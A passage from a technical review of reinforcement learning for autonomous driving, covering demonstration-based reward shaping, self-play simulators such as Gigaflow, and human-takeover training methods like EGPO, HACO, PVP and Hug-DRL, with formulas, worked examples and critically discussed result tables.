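The maximum runs over the recorded states in which the teacher chose a, and d is the distance from s to such a state, measured in standard deviations of the bell curve. The potential is 1 at the recorded state, 0.61 at one standard deviation, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. If the teacher braked with a gap of 20 metres and the standard deviation is 5 metres, braking has a potential of 0.61 at 25 metres and 0.14 at 30. Further away, the potential is close to zero and the learner has to rely on its own experience.

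The potential falls much faster when many quantities describe the state. If two quantities each differ by one standard deviation, it falls to exp(−1), or 0.37. If all 29 quantities that Yan and colleagues used for their highway car differed by that much, it would be about 0.0000005, and the demonstrations would have almost no influence. The designer can widen the bell curves, but then a demonstration of braking for a stopped lorry also raises the potential of braking on an empty road.

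Suay (2016) wanted the potential to reflect the demonstrator's general policy instead of individual recorded samples. Suay's two methods infer a reward from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. One uses this reward as a fixed potential, and the other treats it as a bonus and learns a potential from it, as Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed. Suay relied on their guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but Behboudian and colleagues disproved that guarantee four years later.

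Suay compared these methods in a simple maze and in a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros*, with ten demonstrations of each:

| Method (Suay) | Maze: reward in first episode | Maze: episodes to beat demonstrator | Mario: episodes to beat demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −3,730 | 110 | 11,000 |
| Similarity to demonstrated states | −324 | 136 | 12,000 |
| Inferred reward as fixed potential | −7,973 | 90 | 10,000 |
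| Inferred reward as learned potential | −3,494 | 115 | 4,000 |

The similarity method used the potentials as starting Q-values, so it began at about the demonstrator's level, but it got worse once it explored. The fixed potential made learning fastest in the maze, although its first episode was by far the worst, with a score of −7,973. An ordinary step lost 1 point, hitting a wall lost 10, and an episode lasted at most 6,000 steps, so that score means at least about 200 collisions. A designer who chose a method for a real car by learning speed alone could therefore choose the one that crashes most at the start.

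### Rewards for rare situations

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested the combination on a large scale at Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. Their policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗR] + λE_D[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the expected return in simulated driving. The second, with weight λ, is an imitation term that increases with the probability π(a|s) that the policy gives to the human's actions in the recorded data D. Both terms guide the policy in common situations, but the reward has most of the influence in unusual ones, which the recordings hardly cover.

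The reward could therefore be simple. The car lost reward when it came within a metre of another road user or the edge of the road, so passing a vehicle at 0.4 metres reduced the reward by 0.6. Lu and colleagues relied on imitation for everything else, including traffic rules.

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. A classifier rated how likely each segment was to lead to a collision or near miss. All four policies below trained on the most difficult 10%, and a failure is any collision or road departure:

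| Method (Lu and colleagues) | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial imitation (similar to GAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reward combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation. Over all segments it failed slightly more often, although the difference was within the variation between the three training runs. The combined policy also covered less distance, which gave it fewer opportunities to fail. A small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the car much less safe.

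In the test, the other road users followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and found that in 15 of them another road user ran into the car after it left the human's original course. Adversarial imitation had only 6 such cases in 40, so the test may exaggerate the combined policy's failures. But the reward included nothing about lanes, and in another 7 cases the combined policy strayed into another lane or merged badly, which never happened in the imitation sample.

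### Practice in reconstructed streets

Lu and colleagues' policy received the positions of nearby vehicles as numbers. A policy that works from camera images needs images of what the road would look like after it leaves the recorded path. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) created these images with 3D Gaussian splatting, which turns recordings of a street into a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs that a computer can render from new positions.

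Gao and colleagues give another reason why cloning is insufficient. A cloned policy can learn to continue the car's recent motion instead of responding to the road. This usually predicts human driving well, because cars mostly keep doing what they were doing, but it fails when the car has to brake for something new.

*RAD: Training an End-to-End Driving Policy via Large-Scale 3DGS-based Reinforcement Learning* first trained its policy by imitation on 2,000 hours of expert driving. It then reconstructed 4,305 risky moments in dense traffic, using 3,968 for reinforcement learning and 337 for testing. The policy lost reward for hitting a moving or stationary object, and for straying too far from the human driver's path or heading. Throughout this stage, reinforcement-learning steps alternated with further imitation steps.

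The policy collided in 22.9% of the test scenes when trained with imitation steps only, and in 14.3% with reinforcement learning only. The collision rate was lowest, at 8.9% (30 of 337 scenes), with four reinforcement-learning steps for each imitation step, and rose to 12.5% (42 scenes) with eight. Gao and colleagues compared the mixtures on the same scenes they used for the final comparison with other methods, so the 8.9% probably understates the collision rate somewhat. The threefold reduction they claim for RAD is relative to the best of three earlier imitation methods, which collided in 27.0% of scenes.

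Reinforcement learning in RAD also needed extra training terms that directly indicated what to do. If the car was about to hit something ahead, one term shifted probability from accelerating to braking, and similar terms corrected the steering. When Gao and colleagues removed all these terms, the policy collided in 24.9% of scenes, slightly more than with imitation alone. The terms work much like action advice from a program, so RAD's success is not evidence that demonstrations and a crash penalty are enough.

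RAD learned by trial and error without endangering anyone, but in its reconstructions, as in Waymo's simulation, the other traffic replays a recording and so can't react to the car being trained. Gao and colleagues also report that their system renders pedestrians, unseen viewpoints and dark scenes less well.

### Learning to drive without human driving data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used no recorded human driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In self-play, all the road users in a simulation follow the same policy, which learns from all of their experience. As the policy improves, the traffic it practises in improves too.

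The Gigaflow simulator puts up to 150 road users on a map and gives each one destinations to reach. The reward combines reaching these destinations with avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Each road user has its own weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. A road user can't see the others' weights and has to learn to cope with all kinds of behaviour.

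A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting policy scored higher than the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, though it was not trained on any of them. On one benchmark based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of the collisions both avoidable and the policy's fault. In long simulated drives, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

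This result is strong evidence that a policy can learn to drive competently in simulation without demonstrations. One of the main benefits of demonstrations is that they reduce the practice a policy needs, but this matters little when a million simulated kilometres cost less than $5 and the whole training run costs less than $8,000. However, the result does not show that demonstrations are unnecessary where practice is slow or dangerous, because the policy still had to experience crashes to learn about them.

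The policy also depended on human knowledge, because the lane, traffic-light and stop-sign terms in its reward encode how people drive. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow. They note that without such terms, an agent that only has to reach its destination safely might drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

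Attempts to build on these results have had mixed success. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software, as a step towards deployment in Tartu, Estonia, but the policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance. It is also unclear how much self-play contributes. In *DriveZero* (2026), a self-play policy that controlled up to ten surrounding cars as well as its own during training did about as well on average as one that controlled only its own car, although the self-play policy trained for twice as many updates.

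### Thirty minutes of human driving

A policy that drives well among copies of itself may not drive well among people. Self-play can teach every driver to swerve left to avoid a head-on collision, or every driver to swerve right. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but a driver who swerves left will hit an oncoming driver who swerves right. The figure of 3 million kilometres between incidents comes from traffic in which every driver followed the same policy. The vehicles in the three benchmarks follow simple rules, in one case along paths that human drivers had taken, so the benchmarks are only a limited test of how the policy would interact with people.

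Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving a self-play policy needs to fit in better. They cloned a policy from a small set of Waymo recordings and froze it as an "anchor". They then trained a new policy by self-play with a very simple reward: 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A penalty kept the new policy π close to the anchor τ:

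λ Σ τ(a|s) log [τ(a|s)/π(a|s)]

The sum runs over the possible actions. Suppose the anchor yields at a junction 90% of the time and drives on 10% of the time. With λ = 1, a policy that yields half the time receives a penalty of 0.37, and one that yields only 10% of the time receives 1.76. Lu and colleagues applied imitation only to recorded states, whereas this penalty applies in the states the new policy reaches. The anchor may be a poor guide in some of those states, because it is itself a clone and has the same lack of examples.

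The researchers tested the policies among recorded human traffic:

| Human driving used for the anchor (Cornelisse and colleagues) | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached destination without incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

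Self-play with 30 minutes of human demonstrations caused fewer than half as many collisions as an imitation method trained on 52 days of recordings, which caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. Adding the demonstrations cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but more than doubled road departures, and the share of drives without any incident hardly changed. The experiment also used more human data than those 30 minutes, because the starting positions and destinations of the simulated road users came from Waymo's recordings as well.

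The recorded people could not react to the car, so this test shows whether a policy avoids their usual paths, not whether they would understand what the car was about to do. *TerraZero* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that imitation penalties tie the policy to recorded behaviour when self-play could find something better. The objection is reasonable for emergencies, which the recordings rarely contain, but weaker for conventions such as who goes first, because the best action there is usually the one other people expect.

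These simulations differ from real roads in two more ways. Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same equations as its cars, as *SHRED* (2026) points out, so a policy trained there may be unprepared for a person who stops suddenly or steps sideways. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own dynamics and rewards, still without demonstrations. Gigaflow's policy also receives the positions and speeds of other road users directly, with some added noise, while a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies on simulated camera images instead. It uses a method based on DAgger because large image-based policies would need too much practice with reinforcement learning. The unskilled learner can make mistakes without hurting anyone because it trains in a simulator.

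## Human takeover during training

A person can watch a reinforcement learner drive and take control before an accident, just as a driving instructor with dual controls keeps a beginner safe on a real road. The person keeps their hands near a steering wheel that overrides the learner's steering.

The car in the earlier highway calculation crashes 2.4 times an hour because of random exploratory actions. A supervisor who prevents 95% of those crashes leaves 0.12 an hour, or about one every eight hours. Over 20 hours of practice, the car would crash two or three times instead of 48. The supervisor would have to prevent 99.96% of the crashes to reduce the rate to one in 1,000 hours.

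Human takeover can prevent crashes during training even if the learner learns nothing from it, so the car may still be unsafe without the human. In Yan and colleagues' merging task, the car rarely crashed in training while an expert could override it, but it often crashed in tests without the expert. Most research on takeover is therefore about how the learner can learn from being interrupted.

### What the learner can get from a takeover

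Suppose the car makes one decision a second, and in an hour the supervisor takes over three times for five seconds each. The learner then has 15 examples of what it should have done, three actions of its own that provoked a takeover, and 3,585 seconds of driving that the supervisor left alone.

Human-gated DAgger, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues published in 2019, learns from a person's corrections. The learner drives until the person takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The program adds the person's actions to its demonstrations and trains the policy again by behaviour cloning. In ordinary DAgger, the learner may still be in control while the person supplies the right action. People steer badly when the car doesn't respond to the wheel, so the actions they supply are less accurate.

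The corrections can have little effect on training because other data far outnumber them. If the learner starts with an hour of demonstrations, the 15 corrections make up about 0.4% of its examples. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), a variant by Mandlekar and colleagues, gives the corrections more weight.

A designer can use the three rejected actions by penalizing them. A penalty contains less information than a correction, since it marks one action as bad without identifying a better one. But a learner with Q-values can pass the penalty back to the decisions that led up to the takeover, such as approaching a queue too fast.

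Expert Intervention Learning, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), also learns from the driving that the supervisor did not interrupt. The learner estimates the future cost of each action. Actions that the supervisor tolerated should fall below a threshold, actions that provoked a takeover should lie above it, and the supervisor's own action should have a lower cost than the alternatives. If the threshold is 10 and the learner estimates a cost of 12 for a tolerated action, it has to lower the estimate, but the threshold doesn't determine whether the right value is 9 or 2. With about a minute of human control, the learner acquired basic collision avoidance from scratch. However, the lack of a takeover is only weak evidence of good driving, because a supervisor may let mediocre driving pass if it isn't dangerous.

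Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* that human-gated DAgger discards the learner's own driving and that IWR doesn't discourage the actions that people override. They also argue that both IWR and Expert Intervention Learning treat each step separately, without accounting for how one decision affects later ones.

### Training a program to replace the supervisor

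The supervisor in the example drove for 15 seconds but had to watch for an hour. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to reduce this labour in *Trial without Error* (2017), using Atari games. A person first watched the learner play and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a classifier, the blocker, on the blocked and permitted actions, and it replaced the person for the rest of training.

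The person supervised for about four hours. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the scheme prevented all of them without hindering the learner. A comparison learner without a blocker kept causing catastrophes because it forgot what it had learned about them. When the catastrophes were more complex, the blocker prevented some but not all of them, and the learner found situations where the blocker failed. A learner that tries many actions in search of reward is likely to find such failures, and it will keep exploiting them if the forbidden action brings reward.

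Human takeover requires more labour when dangerous actions are rarer. On the highway, the learner chooses a fatal action 2.4 times an hour. If the blocker needs 1,000 examples of fatal actions, the person has to watch for about 417 hours. A more cautious exploration rule that made these choices ten times rarer would increase this to more than 4,000 hours. Saunders and colleagues also concluded that their implementation would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments.

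### A trained teacher that blocks unlikely actions

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), Peng, Li and colleagues used a program as the supervisor from the start. They ran their method, EGPO, in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates unlimited road layouts with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The supervisor was a driving policy they had already trained by reinforcement learning, with very large batches of experience and a doubled collision penalty.

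At each step, EGPO works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action a in state s.
2. The teacher calculates E(a|s), the probability that it would have chosen a itself.
3. If this probability is at least η, the car carries out the learner's action.
4. Otherwise, the car carries out an action chosen by the teacher, and the program records a takeover.

If the teacher brakes 90% of the time in some state, holds its speed 9% of the time and accelerates 1% of the time, a threshold of η = 0.05 permits the first two actions and blocks the third. Because the rule compares actions with the teacher's behavior rather than checking whether they are safe, it also blocks harmless actions that the teacher rarely takes. The policy trained with this rule still succeeded in 85% of test drives, compared with 57% when Peng and colleagues instead let the teacher take over whenever the car came too close to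 another vehicle or the road edge.

The theory behind EGPO limits how dangerous training can be. Suppose each decision of the teacher leads to an unsafe state with probability at most ε. The expected discounted number of failures during training is then at most

ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where K is the largest range of actions that the rule permits in any state. The term 1/η appears because the learner may favour an action that the teacher rarely takes. If the teacher fails in one decision out of 10,000 and chooses a certain action 5% of the time, that action could be responsible for all the failures, and would then fail once in 500 attempts. A learner that always chose it would fail 20 times as often as the teacher.

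With ε = 0.0001, η = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and two permitted actions, the bound is 2.19, compared with 0.01 for the teacher driving alone. It allows the learner to be 219 times as dangerous as its teacher. The proof also assumes that the learner's action probabilities never exceed 1. This is true when the learner chooses from a short list of manoeuvres, but probability densities over steering angles can be much higher than 1, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the continuous controls in the experiments.

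### Learners that want to be rescued

The EGPO learner receives the ordinary task reward, including the reward earned while the expert drives. This can reward dangerous driving: if every dangerous action makes the expert take over and the expert then makes good progress, the learner can collect a high return without learning to drive. When Peng and colleagues left this problem uncorrected, the car learned to head straight for the edge of the road and completed none of its test drives.

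EGPO prevents this by maximising the return while limiting the expected number of takeover steps to 20 per drive. It subtracts a penalty of λ for each takeover step, and raises λ when takeovers exceed the limit. A simple update made λ swing too far in both directions, so Peng and colleagues adjusted λ with a PID controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Without the controller, test success fell from 85% to 67%.

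On takeover steps, the learner also trains on the difference

Q(s, a_L) − Q(s, a_T)

where a_L is an action from its own policy and a_T is the teacher's. Making this difference smaller lowers the value of what the learner would have done and raises the value of the correction. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data, where a learner can easily overrate actions that the data don't contain. It made a modest difference here, since test success was 80% without it.

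After 200,000 steps, or about 11 hours of driving, the EGPO learner succeeded in 85% of test drives on new roads without a teacher's help, compared with 86% for the teacher. Collisions during training stayed close to zero, and in tests the learner had 0.56 per drive, fewer than the teacher's 1.26. Some learners trained only on recordings of the teacher's driving collided less often. A cloned policy had 0.13 collisions per drive, but it succeeded in only 57% of drives and averaged 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for the EGPO learner. Conservative Q-learning had 0.24 collisions per drive and succeeded in 72% of drives.

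The most basic objection to EGPO is that it needs a teacher that can already do the task. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* raises this and proposes a guide that can stay safe but has no particular task, so the same guide can protect learners with different rewards. EGPO's teacher also learned by reinforcement learning, and EGPO's total of training crashes excludes the ones the teacher had while learning.

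Peng and colleagues also tested EGPO with a human teacher on a single map. The learner practised for 15,000 steps, with about six collisions, and then succeeded in 90% of test drives. A learner with a collision constraint but no teacher reached 94% after 185,000 steps and about 450 collisions. A policy cloned from 15,000 steps of the person's driving, far more than the person drove in the EGPO run, never reached the destination.

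### Human-AI copilot optimization

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, designed their method, HACO, for human teachers from the start. HACO uses no task reward, so the learner finds out about good driving only from when the person takes over and what the person then does.

Instead of estimating a return, the learner estimates a proxy value Q(s, a), a score for how well an action fits the person's intentions. On takeover steps, training lowers the score of the learner's proposed action a_L and raises the score of the person's action a_H, much as EGPO does. On every step, it also moves Q(s, a) towards

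γ[Q(s', a') − α log π(a'|s')]

This is the usual Q-learning target without the reward. It spreads the scores from takeovers to the states that came before them. The second term is an entropy bonus with weight α, which favours varied actions, so the learner keeps exploring the actions the person permits.

A separate estimate covers the future cost of takeovers. The cost of a single takeover is

C = 1 − cos(a_L, a_H)

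where the cosine measures how far the two actions point in the same direction. Write an action as a pair of steering and acceleration. If the learner accelerates, (0, 0.8), while the person brakes, (0, −0.6), the cosine is −1 and the cost is 2. If the learner was already braking with some steering, (0.3, −0.4), and the person brakes in a straight line, (0, −0.5), the cost is only 0.2. The learner pays this cost only on the first step of a takeover. Its policy maximises the proxy value plus the entropy bonus, minus the expected future cost of takeovers.

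When Li and colleagues tried a simpler fixed cost of 1 per takeover, the car learned to stay at its starting point. They attribute this to the person's reaction time, since the learner may already be correcting its mistake when the person takes over, and a fixed cost then punishes the correction. The cosine cost avoids most of this problem, but it ignores the size of the actions, so a learner that brakes gently where the person brakes hard incurs no cost. With no takeover cost at all, the car drove straight for the edge of the road, as in EGPO.

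Frequent short takeovers also worked better than rare long ones. When the person intervened less often and drove for longer each time, the policy succeeded in 40% of test drives instead of 83%, although Li and colleagues ran this comparison only once.

### Fewer crashes, mostly from less practice

These are the main results in MetaDrive:

| Method | Training violations | Training steps | Teacher's effort | Test success | Violations per test drive |
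|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward with collision penalty | 2,768 | 1,000,000 | None | 82% | 0.73 |
| Task reward with collision constraint | 1,840 | 1,000,000 | None | 73% | 0.72 |
| Human-gated DAgger (one run) | 38 | 50,000 | Person supervised | 4% | 2.38 |
| IWR (one run) | 77 | 50,000 | Person supervised | 64% | 3.39 |
| HACO | 30 | 30,000 | Person supervised, drove 8,316 steps | 83% | 0.79 |
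| EGPO | Near zero per drive | 200,000 | Trained policy, no person | 85% | 0.56 |
| EGPO on one map | 6 | 15,000 | Person supervised, drove a small part | 90% | 0.12 |

The first five rows come from Li and colleagues and use the same roads. The two EGPO rows come from separate experiments, and the last row is the easiest test because it uses a single map.

HACO had about 92 times fewer violations than the unsupervised learner with a collision penalty, but it also practised for 33 times fewer steps. HACO had 1.0 violations per 1,000 steps and the unsupervised learner had 2.8, so most of the reduction came from shorter practice. The same was true of the human EGPO trial, which had 74 times fewer collisions than the constrained learner on that map. Shorter practice accounted for a factor of 12 and a lower collision rate for a factor of 6. The differences in rate probably understate how well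 the supervisor protected the car, because the unsupervised learners were fairly competent drivers for much of their longer training, while the supervised learners were beginners for most of theirs.

The supervised car was still far from safe. HACO's training took about 50 minutes, so its 30 violations averaged one every 100 seconds, even with a person holding the wheel. The violations include collisions with traffic cones, and Li and colleagues deliberately scattered obstacles along the roads, but the highway calculation's assumption of a 95% supervisor still looks optimistic.

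HACO's finished policy was no safer than policies trained without a teacher. It committed 0.79 violations per test drive, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for those policies and 0.16 for a human driver. Li and colleagues add that it drives slowly and often yields at junctions, because the person usually intervened by slowing the car down.

HACO used the person's time efficiently. Cloning an hour of human driving, or about 36,000 steps, gave a policy that succeeded in 1% of test drives. HACO used less than a quarter as many human steps, and the person could concentrate on the moments when the learner needed help. In CARLA, with a picture of the road as input, HACO trained for 8,000 steps in ten minutes and matched the success rate of a standard learner trained for 500,000 steps. That rate was only 35%, however, and HACO still had about 12 violations per test drive, compared with 81 for the standard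 learner.

### Fixed values for accepted and rejected actions

Nothing in HACO's comparison between the two actions limits how far apart their scores can drift. Proxy value propagation (PVP), the method of Peng and colleagues, gives them fixed targets. The person's action should have a Q-value of +1 and the overridden action a Q-value of −1. On takeover steps, the learner minimises

(Q(s, a_H) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_L) + 1)²

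Multiplied out, this is

Q(s, a_H)² + Q(s, a_L)² + 2 + 2[Q(s, a_L) − Q(s, a_H)]

The last term is HACO's comparison, and the squares keep both values bounded. On all steps, including those where the person did nothing, PVP also moves Q(s, a) towards γ times the best Q-value in the next state. If γ = 0.99 and a series of unsupervised steps leads to a state where the person's action is worth 1, the value of the action one step earlier tends towards 0.99 and the value of the action ten steps earlier towards 0.90.

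Peng and colleagues explain why a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for overridden ones fails. Q-learning requires the state that followed each action. The car never carried out the overridden action, so the state that would have followed is unknown, and trying the action to find out would defeat the purpose of the takeover. The −1 therefore can't be used, which leaves only the +1. With γ = 0.99, a learner that provokes a permanent takeover would then receive a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while one that drives perfectly by itself would receive 0. In a preliminary experiment, a learner with these rewards learned nothing, no matter how much help it received.

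PVP removes the reward for being rescued, but its labels may teach less about avoiding dangerous situations than they seem to. The −1 for an overridden action doesn't spread to earlier decisions, because the update uses the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the car approaches a queue too fast and the person brakes. Accelerating in that state has a value of −1 and braking has a value of +1, so the fast approach gets a value of 0.99 from the braking. The policy learns how to get out of the situation, but these labels alone give it no reason to stay out of it. HACO provides such a reason by estimating takeover costs separately.

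Peng and colleagues tested PVP in a grid world, MetaDrive, CARLA and the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with people using a gamepad, a steering wheel or a keyboard. PVP learned faster than an ordinary reinforcement learner in these tasks, and people in a user study found it friendlier to work with than other takeover methods.

### A shaping penalty at takeover

Other researchers keep the task reward and add human guidance to it. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents PHIL, a method in which the learner loses 10 points on the first step of each takeover, the same penalty as for a collision. Later steps of the takeover carry no penalty because the person is driving by then.

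The actor also learns to imitate the person's actions on takeover steps, and the learner replays some of these steps more often than others. Like other methods of prioritised replay, PHIL favours steps with a large TD error, but for a human action it adds

exp[Q(s, a_H) − Q(s, a_L)]

where a_L is what the policy would do now. If the critic rates the person's action 2 points higher, this term is about 7.4. If it rates both the same, the term is 1. As the learner catches up with the person in some situation, it spends less time on that example.

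Wu and colleagues argue that the takeover penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because it is a form of potential-based shaping. They assign a potential of −10/γ to every unacceptable state and 0 to all others. Moving from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one then gives a shaping reward of γ(−10/γ) − 0 = −10, which equals the penalty.

This argument has a gap. If the takeover succeeds, the car never enters the unacceptable state, so the next state has a potential of 0 and the shaping reward should also be 0. If the car did enter the unacceptable state and later left it, potential-based shaping would give back 10/γ, or about 10.5 points at their γ of 0.95, but PHIL gives nothing back. The penalty is therefore an ordinary change to the reward, and can discourage the learner from a good manoeuvre that makes the supervisor nervous. The theorem also assumes that people always judge the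 same state in the same way, which Wu and colleagues consider hard to maintain in practice.

PHIL was tested in CARLA on an unprotected left turn, where the learner controlled only the pedals, and on a congested highway, where it controlled only the steering. The teacher was a model trained to imitate a person, so that every method received the same guidance. In the left turn, PHIL needed fewer than 50 episodes to match the best reward that any competing method achieved in 400. The finished policy travelled an average of 21.3 metres before the drive ended, essentially the whole distance, compared with 20.7 for the teacher.

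### Forty people in a driving simulator

In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a related method, Hug-DRL, with 40 participants. The learner had to overtake vehicles on a two-lane road while pedestrians crossed. A participant took over by turning the steering wheel more than 5 degrees, and the learner regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

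Hug-DRL decides how strongly to imitate each human action. The weight is roughly

λᵏ(max[exp(Q(s, a_H) − Q(s, a_L)), 1] − 1)

where k is the number of the episode and λ is slightly below 1. If the critic rates the person's action 1 point higher than the learner's, the weight in the first episodes is about 1.7. With λ = 0.99, it falls to about 0.6 by episode 100. If the critic rates the person's action lower, the weight is 0 and the learner doesn't imitate it. This protects the learner from bad advice only if the critic is right. Early in training it is often wrong, as Rosenstein and Barto pointed out, and the learner may then ignore the corrections it most needs.

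The experiments included two simpler methods. In one, the person's action replaced the learner's in the car and in the critic's training data, but the actor did not imitate it. The other added imitation with a fixed weight. Fifteen participants helped to improve policies that could already do the task. They could intervene for ten episodes, after which the learner continued alone for another twenty:

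| Method (Wu and colleagues) | Mean reward while people could intervene | Mean reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | 1.03 | 0.19 |
| Imitation with fixed weight | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Hug-DRL | 1.02 | 0.92 |

All three methods looked equally good while a person was there to correct the car. With replacement only, most of the benefit disappeared when the person left. Wu and colleagues explain that the critic learned that the person's action was better, but the actor makes only small changes to its current action and didn't reach the person's.

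In tests on new roads, the Hug-DRL policy completed every scenario, while a learner trained without human help completed 84.6%. The two simpler methods did worse than the unaided learner, with 76.9% for replacement only and 65.3% for imitation with a fixed weight, although both had earned higher rewards during training. The percentages are consistent with 26 test drives per policy, so the gap between the unaided learner and replacement only is just two drives. Even so, the results don't support the idea that a takeover makes the finished policy safer regardless of how the learner uses it.

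Wu and colleagues also varied how much the participants had to watch. Under continuous supervision, people drove for 25% of the steps. Under intermittent supervision, they could intervene in only 30 of every 100 episodes, with the monitors switched off for the rest, and drove for 15% of the steps. The difference in reward between the two schedules was not statistically significant, and participants found the intermittent schedule less tiring. This result is useful for training in a simulator, but on a road the intermittent schedule would leave the learner driving with no one able to intervene in 70 of every 100 episodes.

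### From simulators to real vehicles

EGPO, HACO and both of Wu and colleagues' methods learned to drive only in simulators. The tests of PHIL included a wheeled robot about a metre long, but it only carried the computer. The robot received images from CARLA and sent its commands back to CARLA. This shows that the policy can run on a small onboard computer, but not that it can steer a real vehicle.

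The imitation methods reached physical vehicles earlier. Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger in simulation and on a real car, and Spencer and colleagues tested Expert Intervention Learning on a real driving task. In 2025, Peng, Liu and Zhou used a version of PVP to train two physical robots, a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, without a reward function or pretraining. H-DSAC, also from 2025, combines PVP with a learner that estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, and its designers report experiments in simulation and on real roads.

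Training on the two robots took no more than 15 minutes, short enough for a person to watch closely. At HACO's rate of about ten steps a second, the million steps that the unsupervised learners needed in MetaDrive would take almost 28 hours.

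## Guidance that is late, inconsistent or wrong

Takeover methods usually assume that the supervisor reacts immediately, judges the same mistake the same way every time, and drives well after taking the wheel. Real supervisors often react late, judge inconsistently and drive poorly, and a policy trained without accounting for these errors learns the wrong behaviour.

### Twenty metres too late

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and the learner makes ten decisions a second. The learner steers slightly too far, the car starts to drift, and the supervisor needs one second to notice and react. The takeover then comes 20 metres and ten decisions after the error.

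Human-gated DAgger trains only on what the supervisor does after taking over, so its examples show how to return from the edge of the lane but not how to avoid it. Expert Intervention Learning also marks a fixed number of decisions before each takeover as bad and treats earlier ones as acceptable. If it marks five, the last 10 metres count as bad, but the 10 metres before them, including the steering error, count as acceptable. Marking 30 would cover the error but also mark 40 metres of good driving as bad.

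Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, marked 15 decisions, or about 3 metres, for a one-tenth-scale car. They based this number on the car's planning horizon, which was usually much longer than a person's reaction time. A fixed number of decisions does not suit a supervisor whose delay varies.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) expect delays to be common because supervisors get distracted and some errors become visible only once they have accumulated. Supervisors also begin to trust the learner as it improves and wait to see whether it will recover by itself, so takeovers may come later as training goes on. To measure the harm, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot by human-gated DAgger on equally large sets of corrections with different average delays. The policy trained on the most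 delayed corrections failed about three times as often as the one trained on the least delayed. A program acted as the supervisor because the robot is too hard for people to control.

Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), asks the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale. A 1 means that the learner had made only a minor mistake, and a 4 means that the crash had already happened or was unavoidable. The program then learns a cost for every action by comparing short stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than an uninterrupted one, provided the supervisor was at least as strict during the uninterrupted stretch. The model gives the probability that stretch 1 is the worse of the two as

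e^C₁/(e^C₁ + e^C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the total costs. For totals of 3 and 1, this is 0.88. Since only the totals matter, the program can assign most of the cost to the decision that started a drift, if similar decisions keep appearing before takeovers. The policy then learns to copy the supervisor's actions where they exist and to keep the learned cost low everywhere.

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors in a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. A failure in the table is a collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side:

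| Method (Zhu and colleagues) | Highway: distance | Highway: failures | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failures | Intersection: completed | Intersection: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72.2% | 23.6% | 51.3% | 39.9% |
| Human-gated DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61.2% | 36.2% | 52.0% | 44.9% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 100% | 61.0% | 29.9% | 48.1% | 43.8% |
| People compare pairs of stretches | 513 | 83% | 65.4% | 31.9% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
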